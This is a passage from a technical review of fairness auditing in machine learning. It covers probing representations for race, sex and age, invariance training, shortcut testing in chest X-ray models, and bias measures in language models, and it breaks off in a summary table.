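If the result is positive, an auditor can report that the features at a given layer and position encode the recorded attribute in this dataset. The report should include the type of probe, the AUC with its interval, and the AUC from the label alone. The finding holds even if the probe wasn't the best available, since a better one would only detect more. If the probe also beats chance among people with the same label, the auditor can add that the features contain information about group membership that the label doesn't. Neither result shows that the head uses this information or that anyone was treated unfairly.

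A list of the cues that make gender or ethnicity predictable is more useful to an employer than an AUC. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German résumés written by language models, after removing names and replacing gendered wording with neutral terms. Gender was still easy to predict, but ethnicity was only weakly predictable. A small set of words, such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker), kept reappearing as predictors of gender across 30 analyses.

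After a null result, the auditor can report only that the probes used found no group information in a sample of a given size. The report should also state what the audit could have detected, for example: "We had an 80% chance of detecting gender if at least 5% of the résumés contained an explicit marker." If the sample was too small to support such a statement, Hai and Li recommend calling the audit underpowered and drawing no conclusion about the model.

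Even a null result from a large sample can't guarantee a small gap in interview rates, because the limit on that gap depends on the accuracy of the best possible probe, which may be more accurate than the one tested. But if a representation has only a few possible values, the auditor can count how often each value occurs in each group and calculate the best possible probe's accuracy directly, with a margin for sampling error.

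## Training experiments that change how much group information a model encodes

To find out whether encoded group information affects a model's outputs, researchers can train versions of the model that encode group more or less strongly, then compare the gaps between groups in their outputs. Suppose a résumé screener recommends interviews for 50% of men and 30% of women, and versions trained to hide gender have smaller gaps. If the versions share the same data and design, the change in training must have caused the difference, apart from random variation between runs. But this doesn't prove that the encoding caused it, because training a model to hide gender may also make it less accurate or shift all its scores, and either could change the gap.

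### How developers train for invariance

Most methods add a penalty to the ordinary training objective. In adversarial training, the adversary network minimises its error in predicting group from the features, L_adv, while the features and the head minimise

L_task − λ L_adv,

where L_task measures errors in predicting the label and the weight λ sets how much hiding group counts.

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a measured distance between the groups' features, such as the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²). Developers then train the features and head to minimise L_task + λ MMD². For class-conditional invariance, they calculate the penalty separately among people with each label.

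Mislav Balunović and co-workers introduced a third method, fair normalizing flows, in 2022. A flow is a network that can run backwards, so it loses no information about its input. In the original design, each group has its own flow, and training brings the two groups' outputs into the same distribution. Because the flows are invertible, a developer who has estimated the distribution of the original records can calculate how likely any feature value is in each group. This gives the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe,

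B = ½ (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any set of feature values. The calculated value is only as good as the estimate of the original distribution.

Developers can also change the data instead of the training objective. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs reduced how strongly diagnostic models encoded race while preserving overall diagnostic accuracy.

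### The Dutch census

Parikh and colleagues trained 1,800 models on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. They used four versions of each tabular dataset: one with its original base rates, one with equal base rates across groups, and two with half or three quarters of the positive cases deleted from the group that had fewer. They trained 30 models on each version with each of three random seeds, varying the penalty strength, network size and input columns. Their main results come from the versions with half of those cases deleted and, for the invariant models, from flows with the strongest penalty.

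The Dutch census data have 60,420 records. The models predicted whether someone had a high-level occupation. After the deletions, the base rates were 0.20 for women and 0.62 for men.

| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC, everyone | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Probe AUC, people with the same label | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
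| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Task AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Marginal training almost removed sex from the features as a whole, which necessarily almost closed the parity gap. But among people with the same label, sex became slightly easier to predict from the features. Far more men than women had high-level jobs, so the overall feature distributions for the two sexes could match only if men and women with the same kind of job got different features. As a result, the equalized-odds gap grew sixfold. On average, the marginal model overestimated women's chance of having a high-level job by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by about the same amount.

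The class-conditional model kept almost all its accuracy and had the smallest equalized-odds gap. A probe could still predict sex from its features with an AUC of 0.68, but predicting sex from the label alone could reach 0.71. The features therefore retain about as much information about sex as the different base rates would produce by themselves.

Parikh and colleagues also tried matching only the final scores. The parity gap was 0.01 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.26, close to the results from matching all the features, so parity itself accounts for most of the increase in the equalized-odds gap. But the task AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 when they matched all the features, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from making the features invariant rather than from parity.

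The result also held without the deletions. At the natural base rates of 0.33 and 0.63, the marginal model still had an equalized-odds gap of 0.27, and its error rates for women and men added up to 0.70, more than twice the theoretical minimum. However, the result depended on the strength of the penalty. With weights of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the equalized-odds gap was about the same as after ordinary training.

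### Seven tasks, with mixed results

Parikh and colleagues conclude that marginal invariance improves parity but worsens equalized odds. Their main results fit this conclusion on four of the seven tasks.

| Task and groups | Base-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional | Task AUC: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census (sex) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
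| Occupation, Dutch census (sex) | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Violent crime in US communities (Black population share) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Credit default, Taiwan (sex) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (race) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edema on X-rays (sex) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
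| Enlarged heart on X-rays (sex) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On COMPAS, the equalized-odds gap fell slightly under marginal training, but by no more than the variation between random seeds. On both X-ray tasks, the gap fell by about half, and the task AUC dropped by only 0.01.

The tabular results also depend on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. When they used 0.5 instead, marginal training increased the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch census data, from 0.06 to 0.22, so their clearest example is not typical. They note that at 0.5 the marginal models for income, credit and COMPAS gave few people a positive prediction, which makes gaps small without making predictions better. They also write that the crime result holds at both thresholds, but in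 their table the gap falls from 0.27 to 0.19 at 0.5.

These results are consistent with the proof that parity and equalized odds conflict, because the proof doesn't imply that marginal training always widens the equalized-odds gap. The size of the conflict depends on the base-rate gap. For a model whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 0.5, the parity and error-rate gaps must add up to at least 0.21 on the Dutch data but only 0.05 for edema on the X-rays, so marginal invariance forces a much smaller error-rate gap there.

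The edema models also show what happened as the penalty grew:

| Penalty weight | Probe AUC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.839 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.835 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.835 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.830 |

The equalized-odds gap shrank and then grew again as the penalty increased, probably because the strongest penalty overcorrected. If error rates were equal for men and women, and the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.5, the parity gap would be about half the base-rate gap, or 0.05. The ordinary model's parity gap was 0.15, so its predictions exaggerated the difference between men and women. A medium penalty removed most of the exaggeration. The strongest penalty also removed much of the real difference, which probably created an error-rate gap in the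 other direction. The published gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the direction changed.

The probe's AUC was a poor guide to these results. It fell most at the first step, when the equalized-odds gap hardly moved, and barely changed between the last two rows, although the gap more than doubled.

The X-ray features were also only approximately invariant, since a probe AUC of 0.62 is well above chance. In further edema runs with one random seed, Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of many methods. One erasure method lowered the probe AUC to 0.50–0.51, but the task AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. A distribution-matching penalty lowered the probe AUC to 0.51 in one configuration, but none of its versions had a task AUC above 0.82. The loss of accuracy in the main X-ray results may therefore be tiny partly because the group information was not fully removed.

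### Smaller gaps without invariant features

Parikh and colleagues' adversarial X-ray models had smaller equalized-odds gaps than the ordinary models, even though adversarial training failed to remove information about sex. An independent probe still predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.95. The gap was 0.03 for edema and 0.04 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for the ordinary models, and the task AUC stayed at 0.84. These numbers come from separate sets of runs, so the comparison is rough. An auditor who saw only the smaller gaps might have wrongly concluded that removing information about sex had produced them.

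Parikh and colleagues suspect that this explains many earlier reports that hiding group information makes models fairer. Such reports continue to appear, including *AdFair-CLIP* (2025), which used an adversary to train a model that links chest X-rays to text. After training on a few labelled examples, the model improved on the standard model across five measures of unfairness by an average of 44% for race and 36% for gender. These results are good evidence that the training procedure helped on those measures, but they aren't evidence that race and gender had disappeared from the features or that their disappearance caused the improvement.

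The evidence for class-conditional training also calls for some caution, because Parikh and colleagues report inconsistent results for it on tabular data. Their table of individual runs covers the same base rates as their main results and agrees with them for ordinary and marginal models. For class-conditional models, however, the table gives an equalized-odds gap of about 0.43 for US income and 0.12 for COMPAS, while the main results give 0.08 and 0.04. If the larger figures are right, class-conditional training brought little or no benefit on the tabular data. The X-ray results don't have this inconsistency.

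### Shortcut testing

A model can depend on group information for good or bad reasons. *ShortKit-ML* gives the usual definition of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on non-causal correlations that help on the training data but may disappear elsewhere. An example is a model that detects a collapsed lung by looking for a chest tube.

This definition is hard to apply to an attribute such as age, which affects the risk of many diseases. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable.

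For their test, Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, each with a shared feature extractor and two heads, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts age. During training, each head produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the features to reduce that head's errors. They multiplied the age head's gradient by 25 different values, using five random seeds for each. Positive values made the features encode age more strongly, negative values made them encode it less, and zero gave the ordinary disease model.

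They then froze each model's features and trained a new linear predictor of age on them, so that the measure of encoding didn't depend on the head used in training. In X-ray models for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the predictor had an average error of 11.9 years when it used ordinary features, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

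Age doesn't divide naturally into two groups, so they measured unfairness by fitting two logistic curves for how the chance of a positive prediction changed with age, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without it. The average size of the two slopes, s, is zero if neither error rate rises or falls with age. A slope of 0.01 per year changes the odds of a positive prediction by about 10.5% per decade. They tested for a shortcut by checking whether models that encode the attribute more strongly are also more unfair. A positive correlation in the table means that they are.

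| Disease and attribute | Training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Age difference between sick and healthy widened to 11 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results are a good check on the method because Brown and colleagues strengthened the correlation between age and effusion themselves, by dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. The test detected a strong shortcut in the altered data and none in the balanced data. Weakening the model's encoding of age in the altered data roughly halved the unfairness with only a slight loss of accuracy.

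They also compared models that encoded age about equally strongly, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it. The average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for models trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the altered data. A nearly fair model and a very unfair one can therefore encode age to about the same extent. The models differed in whether age helped to predict the label during training.

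In detecting an enlarged heart, some models that encoded race more weakly were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate. This is the best evidence in these experiments that encoded race can be a risk worth removing. On the original effusion data, weaker encoding of age made models slightly fairer but less accurate, so some of the gain in fairness may have come from worse predictions.

The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients in the dataset, the model encoded age strongly, and it detected acne less often in older people. Because the correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant, they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and with about 100 models in each comparison, the underlying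 correlations could easily be equal. Neither correlation measures how much of the unfairness a shortcut explains, since a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects shortcuts but does not measure their impact.

Shortcut testing also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training more than a hundred models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method that takes less compute and works on models that are already trained. The method looks for the parts of an image linked to a shortcut, but the evidence it provides is only correlational.

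*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared* (2026) suggests checking the decision threshold before retraining a model. None of its 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients significantly better for one race than another at either hospital with recorded race, but applying a single threshold to everyone produced different false positive rates across groups. Balancing the pretraining data by race did not reduce the difference. The median difference was 0.096 for models pretrained on race-balanced data, 0.092 for publicly available ones, and 0.093 for one whose image-processing layers started from random numbers.

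### When removing group information improves accuracy

Removal works best when the attribute has only an accidental link to the label. In the digit-recognition example from Schrouff and colleagues, the colour of the added noise strongly predicted whether a digit was small or large in the training data. The model encoded colour almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996 where 0.5 is chance, and had an equalized-odds gap of 0.54. When they balanced the data so that colour and digit size were unrelated, the encoding score fell to 0.49, the gap fell to 0.02, and accuracy on images without the accidental link rose from 72% to 88%.

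Balancing failed when the colour depended on both the digit and the attribute. Encoding stayed at 0.88 and the gap at 0.55, because the same pixels carried information about both.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that removal can't help in this way if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They assume that an ideal ordinary model encodes group information only when it helps to predict the label. Any group information that a method removes must therefore have been useful in the training data. It is equally useful in the test data, so removing it discards useful information. Removal can be harmless only if the link between group and label is weaker or absent where people will use the model.

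Real models don't fully satisfy the assumption. In Parikh and colleagues' edema data, the label alone would predict sex with an AUC of only 0.55, but the ordinary features predicted it with an AUC of 0.98. Much of the information about sex in those features was unnecessary for the diagnosis, which helps explain why removing most of it reduced performance so little.

Jones and colleagues then ran 660 training runs on medical images with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When training and test data matched, adversarial training never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and sometimes reduced it by many percentage points. They also damaged the training data for one group in three ways, while testing on undamaged data:

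- They corrupted the group's images, so that disease looked different in that group.
- They dropped some of its patients, which changed its base rate.
- They changed some of its labels, as a biased record-keeper might.

Adversarial training helped the damaged group only in the first case, and only when the original images revealed group membership clearly. It helped little with altered base rates or labels. This weakens one of the better arguments for marginal invariance, that it could protect people whose labels are wrong. However, Jones and colleagues introduced the label errors themselves, and errors caused by real prejudice may follow other patterns. Most other training experiments can't test this argument, because they measure error rates against the recorded labels.

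Across all three kinds of damage, adversarial training did better when group was easier to predict from the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that when group is hard to detect, its traces are more entangled with signs of disease, so trying to remove them destroys useful information. Sex is very easy to detect on chest X-rays, which is consistent with the small accuracy losses Parikh and colleagues found.

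### The fairest deepfake detector was not the most invariant

A developer can also reduce error gaps directly and leave group information in the features. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector of fake face images on a dataset of more than a million images, with people divided into six groups by gender and skin tone. At each training step, the method searches for the way of combining these groups that makes the detector's errors most unequal, then adjusts the detector so that a single scoring rule works well for all of them. It also penalises differences in false positive rates and samples images equally from each group.

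They tested whether the features revealed group membership by training a linear probe on them to tell the six groups apart. Always guessing the most common group would be right 17% of the time.

| Detector | Probe accuracy | Largest error-rate gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 (no fairness training) | 55.1% | 17.6 points |
| DAG-FDD (fairness training) | 37.7% | 12.2 points |
| PG-FDD (fairness training) | 22.1% | 9.6 points |
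| The new method | 41.1% | 1.5 points |

Among the three older detectors, those that encoded group more weakly had smaller gaps. But the new detector had by far the smallest gap, even though group could be predicted from its features almost twice as accurately as from PG-FDD's. It was also the best at telling real faces from fake ones, with an AUC of 99.4%.

Ezeakunne and colleagues explain that their method restricts how the classifier's errors vary between groups but doesn't restrict what the features contain, so skin tone can stay easy to predict from them. An auditor who ranked these detectors by invariance would have preferred PG-FDD, whose error gap between groups was more than six times as large.

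The four detectors differ in more than their encoding, so the table can't isolate the effect of encoding. The new detector's advantage also varied with the source of the images. On one subset, its error gap was 24 points, which was still less than half of any competitor's.

The good results also apply only to one head on one task. When Pouget and colleagues reused supposedly fair features for tasks not used in training, some of the new classifiers were less fair than classifiers trained on the original data without regard to fairness.

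## Comparisons across models: does stronger encoding go with larger output gaps?

Researchers can also compare many models to see whether those that encode race or gender more strongly have larger output gaps between groups. For each model, they measure the encoding, usually as a probe's AUC, and the output gap, then calculate the correlation r between the two. Suppose four résumé screeners have probe AUCs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their interview rates for men and women differ by 5, 9, 8 and 14 percentage points. Then r is 0.90, close to its maximum of 1. A value near 0 would mean that the gap doesn't tend to rise or fall with encoding.

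Researchers have found high correlations between encoding strength and output gaps in chest X-ray models, but results for language models conflict. A high correlation doesn't prove that encoding causes the gap, because something else, such as the amount of training, may affect both.

### Recognising race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that predicted self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists generally consider it impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays also worked on images from other hospitals.

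Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cue that the networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. The networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

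Most of these networks were trained to predict race, so the results are mainly about what images contain, not what diagnostic models learn or use. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities. But they combined their result with gaps other researchers had reported, and concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability".

Others have since disputed how directly networks recognise race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. They probably inferred race by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

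Hospital procedures are another possible source. Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings, such as the patient's position, contribute heavily to race recognition in chest X-rays, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. For example, if a hospital X-rays one group more often in bed, a network could infer race from signs of a portable machine. If those signs also affected its diagnoses, encoding and the output gap would share a cause. But these settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race from images from a single hospital location or type of equipment.

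### Race in the features of a network that never saw an X-ray

A probe can also succeed because the images contain information about race, even if the model learned nothing about it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, froze several networks and trained a new last layer on each to predict race from X-rays in CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Depending on the racial group, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 for a network trained to detect disease, 0.77 to 0.79 for one trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for one with random weights.

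Disease training therefore added almost nothing to what a linear probe could find in generic image features. Auditors who want to know what a model learned about race should compare its probe score with scores from networks like these, not just with chance (0.5).

Glocker and colleagues then tested whether gaps in diagnosis came from the model or from differences between the patients. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients, and had different base rates for some conditions. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data so that the groups had equal sizes and similar ages and base rates. They also trained a second network to predict race and sex as well as disease. Race was much easier to predict from this network, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe reached on the disease-only network.

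The table gives the differences in error rates between Black and white patients, in percentage points. Black patients had the higher rate wherever there was a difference. MIMIC-CXR is a dataset from a Boston hospital.

| Error | Disease network, original test data | Disease network, resampled test data | Network also trained on race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patient labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 3 | 0 | 2 |
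| Sick patient labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Missed effusion, CheXpert | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Missed effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Resampling almost removed the "no finding" gaps without any change to the network. This suggests that those gaps came mostly from differences in age and base rates, although error rates were still unequal for the patients in the original data. The effusion gaps remained after resampling.

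Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease network used race. In plots of the second network's features, disease varied mainly along one direction and race along others. To see why direction matters, let w be the weights of a linear head and δ the difference between two groups' average features. The gap in their average scores is

w · δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and δ. If ‖w‖ is 1 and ‖δ‖ is 2, the gap is 2 at an angle of 0°, 1 at 60° and 0 at 90°. A linear probe can find the group difference equally well in all three cases if the features vary equally in every direction within each group.

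The last column of the table shows that the network that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps in three of the four rows, and the effusion gap on MIMIC-CXR more than doubled. Its AUC for effusion was unchanged in both groups, so it still ranked patients within each group as well as before, but it gave Black patients lower scores relative to the shared threshold. Each comparison involves only two networks, so some of the change may come from random variation in training.

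### 3,456 X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made a much larger comparison, training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR across four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They measured encoding with a logistic regression probe on each model's last layer of features. They measured the output gap using the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated, which was a false positive for "no finding" and a false negative for the diseases.

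| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and output gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

All five correlations are statistically significant, and this is the best evidence that encoding and unfairness go together. However, the published p-values imply that each correlation is based on roughly 25 to 35 data points, far fewer than the total number of models.

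Yang and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign that models use demographic information as a shortcut, though they also note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The age results are especially hard to interpret because age affects the risk and appearance of many diseases, so a model that detects those diseases well will usually encode age too.

On new patients from the same hospital, several training methods reduced the gaps with little loss of AUC. For example, ordinary models' false negative rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some methods, including adversarial training, closed this gap. But for "no finding", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.85. This fits the mathematical conflict between equalized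 odds and calibration.

### The same models at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that diagnosed well in Boston usually diagnosed well elsewhere, but models that were fair in Boston were not reliably fair elsewhere. For diagnosing effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For diagnosing a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

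A gap can appear without any change to the model. One model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost identical false positive rates for men and women on that dataset. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about three points.

Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer should choose a model for a hospital whose data they don't have. They considered only models with good overall accuracy and compared selection rules in 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute most weakly led to smaller gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A plausible reason is that a small gap in Boston can depend on a balance of errors specific to that hospital, while a model that encodes little group information has less of it to use in its predictions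 at any hospital.

This result is useful, but its statistical support is weaker than it looks. The published p-value for one comparison is below 10⁻⁹⁰, which is smaller than the test could produce from 42 settings. It probably comes from treating 1,000 random resamples of those settings as independent data.

### Later imaging studies

More recent comparisons don't settle whether encoding causes the gaps. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* trained diagnostic models on MIMIC-CXR images prepared in four ways and tested them on CheXpert. It used only frontal views, as Lotter did.

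| Preparation | Probe AUC for race | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.068 |
| Local contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.071 |

Masking gave the weakest encoding and the largest gap, but the gaps were similar and four methods are too few to establish a pattern. On new images from MIMIC-CXR itself, the choice of method made almost no difference to encoding, with AUCs between 0.630 and 0.642, so the apparent benefit of cropping depended on the test data.

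*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found both strong encoding and large gaps in one model. The model could predict race and other attributes much better than radiologists could, and it missed disease disproportionately in Black, female and younger patients. Its gaps were larger than the radiologists' across five datasets. But a model and a radiologist differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that encoding caused the larger gaps.

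A correlation across models may also not hold across patients within each model. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compared three image-processing networks on CheXpert. The more strongly a network encoded age, race and sex, the more private information it leaked about patients. With only three networks, this matching order would occur by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence. Within each network, patients whose attributes were more strongly encoded were no more vulnerable to leakage. All 72 correlations were between −0.035 and 0.035. The study measured privacy rather than diagnostic fairness, but encoding could likewise correlate with error rates across models and not across patients.

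### Stereotypes and decisions in language models

Language researchers study a similar question using the terms intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Intrinsic measures assess a model's representations or associations independent of any particular task, while extrinsic measures assess the results of a task, such as which applicants a model recommends. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, point out that researchers can take intrinsic measures from either a model's internal numbers or its answers to prompts.

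The Word Embedding Association Test compares how similar a model's internal vectors for different words are. If "nurse" has a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and 0.4 to "he", then "nurse" leans towards "she" by 0.2.

Such associations differ from encoding. A model could store each applicant's gender in a separate number unconnected to occupation. A probe would then predict gender perfectly, even though "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Studies of associations therefore give only indirect evidence about invariance tests.

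In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held reliably across settings. They mostly used static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, and their tasks included detecting toxic text and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Other researchers reached different conclusions, and by 2022 some were blaming the measures themselves. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes one comparison that measured intrinsic bias by the probability a model assigned to stereotyped sentences, but extrinsic bias with a separate stereotype classifier on a different dataset.

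### The same measure before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure for both kinds of bias. They gave four language models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. If a model chooses "developer" for 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its bias for that occupation is 30 percentage points. They measured this bias both from the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations and from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

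Across 40 occupations, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate question-answering dataset, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

These are correlations across occupations or similar categories within each model, so they show that prompting preserves the pattern of a model's stereotypes. They don't show that models with stronger stereotypes make more biased choices. A correlation also ignores size, and would be a perfect 1 if prompting halved the bias for every occupation. The average biases, in percentage points, allow a rough comparison between models:

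| Model | Before prompting | After a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| Mistral 3 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |

Llama 3 70B had the least bias on both measures. Among the other three, the model with the most bias before prompting had the least afterwards. Four models are too few to establish whether the two measures are correlated.

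The amount of evidence in a sentence mattered more. After a prompt with examples, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 46 points when grammar and meaning left it unclear whom the pronoun referred to, and 6 points when the sentence had a definite answer. Stereotypes also had much more influence on the other models when the sentence was ambiguous.

### Surnames and selection decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether an association affects decisions when relevant evidence is available. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which are linked to the country's elite. It asked eight language models to divide 100 probability points among possible universities or types of school for people with each surname. The models then scored candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the surname changed but the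 qualifications kept the same.

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The largest difference was 62 points, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But elite surnames had little effect on the scores. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was reliably within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. The other three results were less precise or close to that limit, and elite names had no consistent advantage.

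The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. The first correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Abdullah X also cautions that this estimate is imprecise.

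The near-zero decision effects are stronger evidence, because they show that several models had strong associations without using them much in these decisions. They also make a low correlation likely, since the effects varied little between models. However, the candidates were synthetic, and each came with clear evidence of merit. A model might rely more on a surname when that evidence is limited, as the models did with ambiguous pronouns. The study also concerned social status, so its results may not apply to race or gender.

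### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah et al., 2026) changed models' associations instead of only comparing them. It used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the possible answers "women" and "men". If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.03 and "men" 0.01, their shares of the combined probability are 75% and 25%, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

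Their method retrains the model to minimise

L = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm.

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the alternative more likely. The third penalises the squared difference between their probabilities. The fourth keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original. The third term would not be enough alone because it uses raw probabilities. Reducing the two probabilities to 0.003 and 0.001 would make the penalty very small but leave the 50-point gap between the shares unchanged.

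Arzaghi and colleagues applied the method to three open models, then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk, either by extracting features from them or training them as classifiers. Retraining significantly reduced the stereotypes, and fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding methods that act on the task data or outputs improved fairness further.

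This is better evidence of cause than a correlation across unrelated models, because it compares versions of the same model before and after retraining. It doesn't prove that the weaker stereotypes made the decisions fairer, since retraining may have changed other things too. It also isn't evidence for invariance, because the method aims to balance associations with gender, not to remove gender from the features.

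### Why the correlations differ

These studies differ in what they measure and in what each data point represents.

| Study | Data points | Internal quantity | Output | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | X-ray models | Probe AUC | Gap in error rates | 0.59 to 0.82 |
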